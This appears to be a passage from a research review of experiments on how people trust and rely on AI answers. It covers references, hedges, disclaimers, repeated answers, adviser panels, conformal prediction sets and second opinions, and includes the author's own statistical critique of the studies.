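In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) studied how faulty links affect trust. They showed 4,927 American adults nine of Google's AI summaries, on subjects such as gun control, vaccines and inflation. Some people saw the text without references, and others saw the same text with clickable links. Participants rated each summary on five qualities, including accuracy and completeness, and the researchers averaged the ratings into a trust score from 1 to 7.

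References raised the score by 0.09 points, a very small amount. The main analysis treated each person's nine ratings as independent, which overstates the certainty of the result. A check that shuffled the assignment of people to groups still found an effect, but with a p-value of 0.03.

For people who saw references, Li and Aral replaced one link with a broken or irrelevant one in three of the nine summaries. This lowered trust by 0.02 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. They conclude that references increase trust even when they are invalid. That is likely for broken links, since few people would discover the fault without clicking. The evidence on irrelevant links comes from only two summaries and is so imprecise that such a link might have cancelled the whole benefit of having references. Any other links in the summary still worked, so the experiment does not show how people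 would react if every reference were bad.

Trust ratings of this kind cannot establish whether references help people tell right answers from wrong ones, but two of the nine summaries happened to contain errors. The one on fighting inflation recommended higher government spending and lower taxes, both remedies for deflation, and cited an article about deflation. References significantly raised trust in that summary, but not in the other flawed one, which gave the wrong age range for a vaccine booster. They also significantly raised trust in two of the other seven summaries. Nine summaries are far too few for a firm conclusion, but the references gave readers no obvious protection against the errors.

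Another group saw the same text laid out as a featured snippet and learned that AI had not written it. Their trust was 0.04 points higher than that of people who saw it as an AI summary without references, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The snippet group was also slightly more willing to share the text with a friend.

In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built a tool to help readers see which claims in an AI answer to doubt. It splits the answer into separate claims, matches them with evidence from research papers, marks those without support and lists relevant points that the answer left out. Twenty-six researchers at NASA each worked on improving two AI-written drafts about Mars exploration, using PaperTrail for one and a simpler tool that linked sentences to passages in the papers for the other.

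Participants trusted the AI less after using PaperTrail, rating their trust at 3.7 out of 7 compared with 4.2. But they changed the draft about as little as they did with the simpler tool. The average similarity between the draft and the final version was 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 without it, where 1 means an unedited draft. Many participants blamed the time limit of about 20 minutes per draft, and one wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". Others complained of slow responses and a cluttered screen.

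Editing is an imperfect measure of reliance, because someone who checks a draft and finds it correct has no reason to change it. Martin-Boyle and colleagues counted changed words rather than the errors that remained, so PaperTrail users may have corrected more mistakes with the same amount of editing. The study had 26 participants, so it could also have missed a moderate difference.

Trust ratings and acceptance of wrong answers don't always move together, so the three studies need not contradict each other. In the experiment with Theta, adding links to a bare wrong answer made people less likely to accept it, but raised their rating of how well the response justified its answer from 2.8 to 3.9 out of 7. They also became more confident in their own final answers. If this experiment, like Li and Aral's, had not measured acceptance, the links would have seemed to cause overtrust. PaperTrail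 lowered trust by pointing out flaws, but correcting them took time and effort that participants didn't have or didn't want to spend.

### "I'm not sure, but..."

A hedge is a phrase that expresses doubt about an answer. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested two kinds with 404 Americans, who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could search the web. One group had no AI. The other three groups saw AI answers based on real responses from Microsoft's Copilot, four right and four wrong. In one of these groups, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". In another, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The third was a control group that saw no hedges.

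The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge gave no information about whether an answer was right. The acceptance rates in this table are derived from the study's estimates of how often people answered correctly.

| Group and type of answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Control, no hedges | 88.5% | 67.0% |
| First-person group, unhedged answers | 92.2% | 56.4% |
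| First-person group, hedged answers | 89.2% | 48.0% |
| Impersonal group, unhedged answers | 94.8% | 67.2% |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 83.1% | 52.0% |

Both hedges lowered acceptance of wrong answers more than acceptance of right ones. The first-person hedge lowered acceptance by 8 points for wrong answers and 3 for right ones, and the impersonal hedge lowered it by 15 and 12. The analysis was exploratory, and the researchers do not report whether the differences between these drops are significant.

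The phrase improved discrimination even though it was placed at random, probably because it prompted people to look elsewhere. In the first-person group, people said they had searched the web for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. Some of the caution seems to have spread to unhedged answers, since this group accepted fewer unhedged wrong answers than the control group did. Overall, the first-person group answered 73% of questions correctly, compared with 64% for the control group.

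On these figures, a first-person hedge prevents more false beliefs than it causes only when the answer has less than about a 74% chance of being right. For the impersonal hedge, the threshold is about 57%. These thresholds leave out the effect on unhedged answers, but they suggest that an accurate assistant should hedge only answers that are much less certain than usual.

People who had no AI did best, answering 74% of questions correctly. On the four questions that Copilot got wrong, they answered 65% correctly, compared with 33% for the control group. The control group did better on the other four questions, so the two groups would have scored the same if the AI had been right about three quarters of the time.

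As in other studies, people's accounts of their checking did not match the records. Depending on the group, they said they had relied on their own reading of the linked sources for 64% to 72% of answers, but they clicked a link for only 31% to 35%. Some may have counted reading the titles of the links, which would not appear in click records. One participant assumed that an answer was right if a link's title agreed with it.

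### Plain statements and well-placed hedges

Leaving out hedges also affects how people read an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) asked 25 people to play a trivia game with a fictional AI called Marvin. For each of 106 questions, mostly about little-known capital cities, participants saw only the opening words of Marvin's reply and chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer later. They relied on it nearly 90% of the time when it began with an expression of certainty and about 10% when it began with a hedge. Plain openings, such as "The answer is", had almost the same effect as expressions of certainty.

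Participants had only the wording to judge by, so the percentages would probably be less extreme in ordinary use. Still, the result suggests that people take the absence of a hedge as a sign of certainty. A featured snippet or spoken answer that simply states a fact may therefore seem more certain than is justified.

Three more groups of 25 people saw Marvin's full answers and learned after each round whether they had chosen well. In one group, Marvin sounded certain only when it was right and hedged only when it was wrong. After 20 rounds, these people relied on 99% of the confident answers and about 1% of the hedged ones. Zhou and colleagues excluded the worst-performing fifth of participants, which would have made people look better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

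In another group, Marvin gave five confident wrong answers during the first 20 rounds, and people relied on them 73% of the time. In the remaining 30 rounds, its wording again always indicated whether its answer was right, but people made the right choice only 86% of the time. A third group, which instead saw five right answers with needless hedges early on, did better later, making the right choice 98% of the time.

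A hedge can therefore be very helpful if the model uses it when its answer is more likely to be wrong. The 2023 models that Zhou and colleagues tested did not do this well. When the researchers told them to express their level of certainty or explain their reasoning, 53% of their certain-sounding answers were right, compared with 32% of the doubtful ones. Without such instructions, the models seldom expressed how certain they were. Newer models may do better, and Steyvers and colleagues found that matching the wording to a model's internal confidence helps people tell right answers from wrong ones.

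Companies may have a commercial reason to avoid hedges. Developers train chat assistants partly with a reward model, software that scores responses according to what human raters preferred. Zhou and colleagues had one such model score a set of openings. Plain statements averaged 4.0, expressions of certainty 0.8 and hedges −1.9. In the datasets behind that model, raters had also chosen hedged text slightly less often than plain text. Users may share this preference. In the medical experiment, people who saw first-person hedges were less willing to use the system again (2.9 out of 5, versus 3.3 in the control group), even though they had answered more questions correctly.

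### Standing warnings

Many chat assistants display a warning that AI can make mistakes. Because the same warning accompanies every answer, users can't tell from it which answers are wrong. Like a randomly placed hedge, it can help users distinguish right answers from wrong ones only by prompting them to think or check.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) compared such a disclaimer with two other aids. The study gave 400 people two difficult logic questions from the American law school admission test and asked them to estimate by eye how many chickpeas were in one photographed jar and how many jellybeans were in another. Participants answered, saw good or bad advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and answered again, with a bonus for accuracy. One group saw only the advice. The other groups saw it with a disclaimer encouraging them to verify it, with uncertain words highlighted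 in colour, or rewritten as guidance that did not state the answer.

This design separates reliance from agreement better than the experiment with Theta did. When someone's first answer differs from the advice, their second answer shows whether the advice changed their mind. Bo and colleagues counted a decision as good if the person switched to the advice when it was better than their own answer, or kept their own answer when it was better.

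The aids reduced overreliance, but they generally also made people less likely to take useful advice. Only the disclaimer improved decisions overall, and only on the logic questions. This may be because readers can check the argument in logical advice for flaws, but cannot verify an estimate of 856 jellybeans from a photograph. If so, a warning to check an answer helps only when the user can check it.

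Guidance without a stated answer made people better at keeping their own sound judgments on both tasks, but they took significantly longer. The extra time may be worthwhile for a student practising for an exam, but someone who asks a voice assistant for the boiling point of a liquid would probably find such guidance useless. In some conditions, participants gained more confidence after a bad decision about the advice than after a good one, so the aids did not reliably improve calibration.

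Li and Aral tested a longer notice, which one group read before seeing any summaries. It was based on Google's description of its AI search feature and listed limitations such as misinterpreted sources, misidentified facts and bias. The notice had no effect on trust on average, but it increased trust among people who had never used generative AI. It also claimed that high-quality web results helped to reduce such errors, and newcomers may have remembered that claim better than the list of faults.

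## Experiments that show several answers from a language model

Hedges and warnings tell people that an answer may be wrong, but showing them the same model's other answers to the same question gives them a reason to think so. In 2023 ChatGPT sometimes named Japan as the country with the highest life expectancy and sometimes Hong Kong, according to *One vs. Many* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2024). Anyone who saw both answers would know that at least one was wrong, but someone who asked once would probably believe whichever answer they got.

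### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model builds its response one piece of text at a time. It calculates how probable each possible next piece is, and the software picks one at random, favouring the probable ones. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks an improbable one. One early pick can settle the whole answer. Suppose that after the words "The country with the highest life expectancy is", the model gives "Japan" a probability of 60% and "Hong Kong" 40%. About four in ten users will then read that it is Hong Kong, followed by a few sentences of support, and nothing on the screen will show that the model was more likely to answer Japan.

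Lee and colleagues asked ChatGPT 20 questions about common misconceptions several times, sometimes rewording the question or asking whether the answer was correct, and compared 60 pairs of responses. The most common difference was in wording alone, so a person who asks twice will often get the same answer in other words. Other pairs gave the same main answer with different or fuller details, and some gave different main answers.

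Newer models' answers still vary, though less than those of older models. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The tasks come in groups of four close variants. Each model attempted every variant six times, and the researchers used these attempts to calculate how often it would get all four variants right four times each, or 16 out of 16. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try but averaged 86% on the stricter measure.

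Most of that drop comes from varying the task, not from repeating it. When given exactly the same task four times, the five best models were right every time on 94% to 98% of tasks. If failures were unrelated, a model with a 95.5% chance of success on each of four different tasks would succeed on all four about 83% of the time, close to the 86% that Kelly and colleagues found. When a leading model failed within a group of four variants, it usually failed on only one.

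So a slightly different question can expose a weakness that repeating the original would miss. But users can't easily test an answer this way, because changing the question may also change the right answer. If a second picture contains a different number of mugs, for example, the two counts can't be checked against each other.

These failure rates do not apply to ordinary searches. The researchers kept only tasks that at least one earlier model had failed. More than half of those tasks involve a picture, and pictures are where the models made most of their mistakes. The models also could not search the web. People got 91% of the original tasks right on one try, but the researchers did not test them on the variants or ask them the same thing twice.

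### What agreement between answers is worth

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time on questions with two possible answers, and a user asks each question twice. If the errors are independent, both answers are right 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and both are wrong 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). The two answers therefore agree on 68% of questions, and when they agree, they are right 94% of the time (64 ÷ 68).

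But errors may not be independent. Another model with the same 80% accuracy might always answer 70% of the questions correctly, always answer 10% wrongly, and in effect toss a coin on the remaining 20%. Agreement is then worth much less:

| Two answers to the same question | Independent errors | Some stable errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64% | 75% |
| Both wrong | 4% | 15% |
| One right, one wrong | 32% | 10% |
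| Agreeing answers that are right | 94% | 83% |

For the second model, agreement raises the chance that an answer is right from 80% to only 83%, because asking again doesn't reveal stable errors. If the first answer is wrong, the second will contradict it 80% of the time when errors are independent, but only 25% of the time for the model with stable errors. Even ten identical answers in a row from the second model would have only about an 87.5% chance of being right, because the repeats would rule out nearly all the coin tosses but none of the stable errors.

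For both models, disagreement lowers the chance that the first answer is right from 80% to 50%, so the user has good reason to look elsewhere.

When errors are random, agreement between answers is more valuable on questions with many possible answers, because two random mistakes seldom match. Having many possible answers doesn't help when the model repeats the same error, which may happen because it learned a popular misconception or finds the same bad page each time it searches the web. Kelly and colleagues found another cause in 8% of wrong answers, where the model solved the familiar version of a puzzle without noticing a changed detail, or accepted a false premise. Repeating a question also doesn't guarantee that the right answer is among those shown, although statistical methods can build sets of answers that include it at a chosen rate.

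Their results give some idea of how stable real errors are. The last column of this table is a minimum calculated from the other columns, on the assumption that a model that failed all four tries gave the same wrong answer each time.

| | Right on one try | All four tries right | Mixed results | All four tries wrong | Four matching answers right (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 0.4% | 2.1% | 98% |
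| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 2.3% | 2.1% | 98% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 60.9% | 24.5% | 14.6% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 31.0% | 16.4% | 76% |

If Flash-Lite's errors were independent, four matching answers would be right at least 96% of the time. The actual minimum is 76%, not far above the 69% for a single answer. Repeating the question is least informative for GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model in the test. When it failed a task once, three more tries would also have failed more than 90% of the time, so four matching answers from it may be hardly more reliable than one.

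The true figures could be higher, since a model that miscounts the mugs may get a different wrong number each time. The chosen tasks may also have made models more likely to repeat the same error. Still, the comparison suggests that repeated answers are most useful with weaker models, whose mistakes vary more.

Longer lists of answers have a different problem, because some disagreement becomes almost inevitable. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) calculated what a user would see if shown every vote from a panel of independent advisers. With 20 advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right in more than 99.999% of cases, but at least two advisers dissent about 61% of the time. A user who treated any disagreement as a sign of failure would therefore reject many answers that are almost certainly right.

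If advisers are independent and equally accurate, the chance that the majority is right depends on how many more votes it has than the minority. When each adviser is right 70% of the time, the majority in an 8–6 split is right 84.5% of the time, the same as two advisers who agree, because six votes on each side cancel out. Few people are likely to interpret a split this way. Sasahara and colleagues add that advisers who make similar errors can be unanimously wrong more often than independent advisers would be, and people can't tell from unanimity alone whether a panel is right.

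### One, two or three passages

Lee and colleagues tested how readers handle such disagreement. They asked 252 people in the United States and Britain which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science, then showed them one, two or three passages from an AI assistant called Infomigo. The researchers had adapted the passages from real ChatGPT responses. Some gave the right answer, the United Kingdom, and others gave Germany, with supporting details to match. Passages with the same answer differed only in wording. The researchers assigned 18 people to each of the 14 possible combinations and orders, so some saw only right answers, some only wrong ones and some both.

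Participants could not look anything up. After reading, they answered three comprehension questions, one about the main answer, one about a detail that depended on it, and one about a detail that every passage shared. They also rated the AI's ability.

People who saw contradictory passages thought less of the AI. One wrote, "You can't trust it to give you a real answer". Others still thought its reasoning was sound, because each passage made sense by itself.

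Lee and colleagues also report that people understood more when the passages disagreed, and that two passages worked better than three. But average scores were about the same for people who read consistent passages and people who read contradictory ones. The benefit of disagreement appeared only in a regression, a statistical model that adjusts for other differences between the groups. Readers' comments offer some support for it, with one saying that "the differences forced me to stop and consider the information".

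The regression is weaker evidence than it seems. It was meant to separate the effect of disagreement from the effect of how many passages were right, but no statistical adjustment can do this with two passages, because they disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. The effects can be separated with three passages, because the majority can be right with or without a dissenter, and in that comparison disagreement had no significant effect on comprehension. The lower ratings of the AI are more trustworthy, since they appear in the raw averages and with both two and three passages.

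The claim that two passages beat three has another problem. When the researchers reweighted their data to simulate models with 50% to 98% accuracy, two passages improved comprehension at every level and three generally reduced it. The researchers suggest that people given three passages had too much to read, so they skimmed and followed the majority. That is plausible, but the advantage of two passages over one grew as the simulated model became more accurate. At 98% accuracy, two passages almost never disagree, so disagreement can't explain the advantage. The comparison at that level depends almost entirely on the 18 people who saw one right passage and the 18 who saw two right ones.

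The paper also counts how many people abandoned their first answer for the one in all or most of the passages. Combining its groups gives this table:

| First answer | Passages shown | Switched to the majority answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | All right | 36 of 38 (95%) |
| Wrong | Two right, one wrong | 27 of 38 (71%) |
| Right | All wrong | 18 of 19 (95%) |
| Right | Two wrong, one right | 11 of 16 (69%) |

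People who saw consistent passages nearly always believed them, even when they had already known the right answer. A dissenting passage made people less likely to change their initial answer, by 24 percentage points when the majority was right and 26 points when it was wrong. The groups are small, but there is no sign that disagreement helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. As with hedges and warnings, similar reductions in both cases can leave people worse informed when most answers are right.

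Lee and colleagues had participants rate their confidence before and after reading, but did not measure calibration by comparing these ratings with whether the answers were right. A lower opinion of the AI might therefore have been more accurate or less accurate. All the results also come from one question and one pair of rival answers.

The researchers recommend showing one response from models that are right more than 90% of the time and two from less accurate models. This advice is more consistent with the arithmetic of stable errors than with their own simulation, where a second passage helped most with the most accurate models.

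### Ten responses at once

In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) showed people ten responses at a time. Their 19 participants, nearly all graduate students, each considered one of four questions: who invented the lightbulb, whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn and why, how to keep a healthy work-life balance, or a riddle about three women's siblings. Each participant saw a single response from GPT-4, a set of ten, and another set of ten with similar sentences highlighted in matching colours. Half saw the single response first, and the rest saw it last.

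After each display, participants filled in questionnaires about their effort, their trust in the AI and how human it seemed. The researchers found no significant differences between the displays. With only 19 participants, they could easily have missed a moderate effect, and they acknowledge that some participants may not have read the ten responses closely. They did not score whether participants reached the right answer.

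In interviews, participants interpreted the same kind of evidence differently. Several took agreement between answers as proof that they were correct. One participant who had read about Jupiter said that if the main answer were always the same, "I wouldn't even check Google". GPT-4 was right about Jupiter, but the same wrong answer every time would have looked just as convincing. Another participant, who had the lightbulb question, took the variety of facts in the responses as a sign that the system was "really knowledgeable", while admitting that some might not be true.

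Seeing many different answers had the opposite effect on a participant with the riddle, who said, "I think, okay, it has no idea what it's talking about". Designers of such displays hope for this reaction. The same person had been more inclined to trust a single response.

The riddle also shows how readers can go wrong by choosing the most common answer. Keira and Clarissa have brothers and Olive has a sister. Keira is the oldest in her family and the other two are the youngest in theirs, so only Clarissa can have an elder brother. Yet eight of the ten responses printed in the paper begin by naming Keira, and two begin by naming Clarissa. Swoopes and colleagues ask what happens when a model produces the wrong answer more often than the right one.

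A careful reader could also have noticed that some of the responses contradict themselves. One names Keira, then works through the clues and concludes that it must be Clarissa. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, contradictions within a single response made people less likely to accept wrong answers, so reading one response closely might give part of the benefit of seeing ten.

Participants seemed to welcome some variety when they asked for advice. One said that with more responses they could always find something to approve of. That may be harmless when the question is how to relax after work, but a person choosing a medical treatment could use a varied list to justify a decision they had already made.

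Swoopes and colleagues note that Bard, Google's chat assistant at the time, could return three responses at once. Lee's team found no gain in comprehension with three passages, but their participants had to read all the passages before answering, whereas a Bard user could stop after the first response.

### Panels of AI advisers

A user can ask several models instead of asking one model again. This helps only if the models make different mistakes, and they often make the same ones. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models from three rival companies. In one group of spatial tasks, 15 of the models failed on the same variant, while the other three variants caused few problems.

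Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, measured how much people follow a panel of AI advisers that agree. Most of their 348 participants, recruited through a Japanese crowdsourcing site, received advice from one, three or five advisers. Each person made 50 predictions of one type: whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed dater would want to meet a partner again. They answered, read each adviser's prediction with a short explanation, and then answered again.

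Each adviser was a decision tree (a simple program that applies a series of yes-or-no rules) rather than a language model, though GPT-4o wrote the explanations. Every tree was right on 35 of the 50 cases, or 70%, but which cases it got right differed from tree to tree.

Three advisers were somewhat better than one. Average accuracy on incomes rose from 70.6% to 73.7%, and median accuracy on dating rose from about 64% to 68%. Accuracy on reoffending did not differ significantly, and five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task. The gains were modest, given that anyone who copied a single adviser would have scored 70%.

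Unanimity had a much larger effect. This table covers cases where a participant's first answer differed from the majority answer of the three advisers. The figures for wrong majorities are calculated from the share of participants who kept their correct first answer.

| Task | Advisers | Switched to a right majority | Switched to a wrong majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | All three agree | 90% | 79% |
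| Income | Two against one | 46% | 40% |
| Reoffending | All three agree | 54% | 58% |
| Reoffending | Two against one | 31% | 25% |
| Dating | All three agree | 59% | 68% |
| Dating | Two against one | 37% | 35% |

When all three advisers were wrong, 21% to 42% of people kept their own right answer. When one adviser dissented, 60% to 75% did. But a dissenter also made people less likely to follow a right majority, by a similar amount. The two columns differ by at most 11 points in any row, and in two rows people followed wrong majorities more often than right ones. As in the experiment about Nobel laureates, disagreement changed how much people followed the AI but didn't make them much better at judging when to follow it.

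Following a unanimous panel was still sensible here, because the trees were more accurate when they agreed. Participants' confidence also moved in a suitable direction, rising after unanimous advice and falling after a two-to-one split, although the researchers did not measure how well it matched correctness. With five advisers, a three-to-two split lowered confidence on two of the three tasks and did not improve accuracy on any of them. Some participants said disagreement confused them.

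*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested an AI that combined several kinds of input and could show what each one suggested. The researchers made its overall advice right 75% of the time whether these suggestions agreed or conflicted, so agreement did not predict accuracy. People still followed the advice more when the suggestions agreed. In such a system, the suggestions may all come from one underlying model, which would make their agreement weak evidence for the same reason that a repeated answer is.

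Experts playing for points did much better than participants in the other experiments. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, ran two trivia tournaments with 23 experienced players, who formed nine teams. On one type of question, each team agreed on an answer, saw answers from two AI agents with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer. The questions were hard for people and for AI. The teams' first answers were right 43% of the time, a randomly chosen agent's answers 59%, and the teams' final answers 82%.

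The teams gave up a right answer for a wrong one from an agent in only 1.7% of cases, but that rate rose above 10% when both agents gave the same wrong answer. Agreement misled teams more seriously when their first answer was wrong. One agent repeating the mistake seems to have been enough to convince them, as they then rejected the other agent's right answer 64.5% of the time, compared with 3.9% overall.

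Gor and colleagues observed these differences rather than creating them by experiment, so agreement may not be the whole cause. People may also feel unsure about the questions on which two agents make the same mistake, and a wrong answer that occurs to both a team and an agent is probably tempting.

The players also got better at picking the right agent when the two disagreed, improving from 27% to 75% over the rounds. Unlike a person reading two conflicting passages alone, they had teammates to argue with, explanations to compare and a running score that showed which agents had been right.

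## Experiments with answer sets and second opinions

A language model asked the same question ten times may never give the right answer. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for choosing which candidate answers to show so that the right one is among them at a rate the designer sets, such as 90%. It is simplest to apply to questions with a fixed list of options, and the main experiments with people have used such questions.

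### How conformal prediction builds an answer set

Suppose a model answers multiple-choice questions by giving each option a probability. The designers hold out some questions whose answers they know, and for each one they measure how badly the true answer fits the model's probabilities:

**score = 1 − the probability the model gave to the true answer**

A true answer with a probability of 95% scores 0.05, and one with a probability of 10% scores 0.90. The designers sort these scores from lowest to highest and pick one as a threshold. If there are n held-out questions and the designers will accept a miss rate of a, the threshold is the score at this position:

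**position = (n + 1) × (1 − a), rounded up**

With 99 questions and a miss rate of 10%, the position is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the software shows every option that scores 0.85 or less on each new question, which means every option with a probability of at least 15%. A longer list means the model is less certain. If the model gives one option 94%, the user sees only that option. If it gives the four options 48%, 27%, 20% and 5%, the user sees the first three.

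The method works because the true answer to the new question also has a score, although nobody knows it yet. If the new question is of the same kind as the other 99, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the combined order. It has a 90% chance of falling in the first 90, in which case the set contains the true answer. This holds for both good and poor models, but poor models produce larger sets. *Conformal Sets in Multiple-Choice Question Answering under Black-Box Settings* (2025) confirmed this for language models, where the better ones reached the same coverage (the share of sets that contain the right answer) with smaller sets.

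The guarantee holds only on average. If 80 questions in 100 are easy and their sets always contain the right answer, half of the sets for the 20 hard questions can miss it and coverage will still be 90%. The set also doesn't show the user how likely each option is. Three options might have probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20%, or all be about equally likely. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that the theory does not settle how a person should best use a set.

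### Answer sets, fixed lists and single guesses

In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) tested whether varying the length of a list of possible answers helps people. They gave 450 people one of three tasks. Some had no help, some always saw the model's three most likely answers, and some saw a conformal set, whose length varies. The researchers matched the two kinds of list on how often they included the correct answer, and told participants that rate.

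| Task | Options | Average set size | Model's first choice right | Gain over lists of three (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name an object after seeing a photo for 0.22 seconds | 20 | 1.7 | 83% | 0.5 |
| Name the emotion in a Reddit comment | 10 | 2.5 | 67% | 0.4 |
| Say what kind of thing a name refers to | 20 | 1.8 | 91% | 0.7 |

On every task, people given conformal sets were more accurate than those given lists of three or no help, and all the differences were significant. On the emotion task, people were right 59.1% of the time with conformal sets and 55.4% with lists of three. When the researchers repeated that task with slightly longer sets (2.8 answers on average), accuracy was 56.9%.

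Sets helped most when they contained a single answer. Part of the benefit therefore came from leaving out alternatives when the model was confident, so the experiment supports showing several answers less strongly than the paper's title suggests. The experiment also had no group that always saw one answer. On the emotion task, people shown sets were right 59% of the time, but they would have been right 67% of the time if they had copied the model's first choice. Copying the first choice would also have beaten people shown sets on the task with names.

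Sets can also pass on a model's weaknesses. On objects the model recognised poorly, such as bandages and batteries, people with sets tended to do worse than people without help. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024) reports that sets improved accuracy in most cases, but helped less, and sometimes did harm, for groups of people on which the model was less accurate. Adjusting the sets to give every group the same coverage widened the gap, probably because the groups the model handled badly then needed longer lists.

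*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) included the missing comparison with a single answer. In the experiment, 600 people each labeled 16 photographs, choosing from 1,000 possible labels. They worked with no help, with the model's best guess, with its ten best guesses or with a conformal set, and could search for labels that were not on the list. Twelve of the 16 photographs were heavily distorted, for example by blur or artificial snow, in ways that the held-out photographs were not.

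Overall, people were right 41% of the time without help, 63% with one guess, 64% with ten and 66% with a set. These similar averages hide large differences among the distorted photographs:

| Distorted photographs | One guess | Ten guesses | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy for the model | 90% | 86% | 80% |
| Hard, with sets of about 30 labels | 17% | 36% | 45% |
| Hard, with sets of about 91 labels | 41% | 30% | 51% |

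Sets did worse than a single guess on the easy photographs, where the model's best guess was always right, and better on the hard ones, where it was almost always wrong. If the two hard rows count equally, sets beat a single guess overall only when more than about a third of the photographs are hard, which means the model's best guess is right less than about two thirds of the time. On the hard photographs with the longest sets, people without help did as well as people with sets (52%).

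The comparison is imperfect because the single guess and the ten guesses came with the model's probabilities and the sets did not. A person who sees "98%" beside a label has another reason to accept it. Participants didn't seem to notice which display helped them most. On average, they offered between $1.70 and $1.84 to use their display again, whichever display they had used.

### Limiting people to the set

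In both experiments, people could choose an answer outside the set. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested what happens when people cannot. Their 2,751 participants made 194,407 choices about noisy photographs from 16 categories, such as clocks and elephants. People working without the system were right 76% of the time, and the model was right 85% of the time. One version of the system offered only the labels in the set, and another added an "Other" button that led to the remaining labels.

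People did better without the button at every coverage level that gave competitive results. With the button, they found the right label outside the set in fewer cases than they missed it when it was in the set. This only partly explains the difference, since some of those misses were wrong choices within the set, which people can make with or without the button.

The restriction can harm people who would have been right alone, because a person who recognises the elephant must give a wrong answer if the set leaves it out. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) presents a way to keep such cases below a chosen rate, but reports that designers must give up some accuracy to do so. A company can impose this restriction on workers who label images, but a chat assistant cannot stop its users from believing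 an answer that isn't on the list.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) shows that, for many kinds of data, conformal prediction cannot produce the sets that would make people most accurate. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) reports that the 2024 paper's alternative method led to higher human accuracy than standard conformal sets. One possible reason is that removing a tempting wrong option helps people more than removing one they would never have chosen.

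### Second opinions

A second opinion adds an answer from a different adviser, so the answer set contains at most two answers. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) asked people to judge whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative, with advice from an AI that was right about 15 of them. The first of their three experiments had 428 participants, some of whom also saw another person's judgment of each review. The researchers chose these peers so that they agreed with the AI on about 77%, 50% or 30% of the reviews.

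Second opinions made people less likely to accept wrong AI advice (overreliance) but more likely to reject right advice (underreliance). Even opinions from peers who usually agreed with the AI lowered acceptance of its wrong answers by 12 percentage points and of its right answers by 6. Because the AI was right three quarters of the time, this would prevent about 3 errors per 100 reviews but cause 4 to 5 new ones. The overall change in accuracy was not significant. With effects of this size, second opinions would improve accuracy only if the AI were right less than about 66% of the time. That threshold is close to the one implied by the labelling experiment, though this may be a coincidence.

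The effect of agreement and disagreement on individual reviews can be estimated from the paper's statistical model. These figures are for a typical participant and review, with peers who usually agreed with the AI:

| Share who followed the AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No second opinion | 87% | 79% |
| Second opinion agrees | 83% | 71% |
| Second opinion disagrees | 67% | 55% |

Disagreement made people less likely to follow the AI by 20 points when it was right and 24 when it was wrong, so it hardly helped them distinguish right advice from wrong. Agreement did not raise people's reliance on the AI, and lowered it when the AI was wrong. Participants may have carried over doubts from other reviews on which the advisers disagreed. Lu and colleagues suggest that people used the amount of disagreement to estimate how good the AI was overall, without working out who was right about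 each review.

Participants may have had little else to go on. The reviews were 280 to 300 words long, yet the median participant finished the whole experiment in 176 seconds. Reading all 20 reviews in that time would require a speed of about 1,900 words a minute, several times the normal rate. Most participants must have skimmed or skipped the reviews, so the results show how hurried people use advice as a shortcut. People may search the web in the same way, but the results are less informative about someone who has read the evidence and wants another view.

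The 240 people who assessed used-car prices in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reacted differently to conflict. Their decisions did not change when they saw that the AI's conclusions from the photographs and the specifications disagreed. The AI's overall advice may have seemed to settle the conflict for them, whereas the people judging film reviews had to settle it themselves.

In Lu and colleagues' second experiment, with 516 people, two of the four groups that saw second opinions were significantly less accurate than people who saw only the first AI's advice. The researchers told some participants that the second opinions came from another AI, although they were the same human judgments as before. This label made no significant difference to reliance. Tsuchiya and Baba likewise found that giving AI advisers a more human manner did not, on average, make people conform more.

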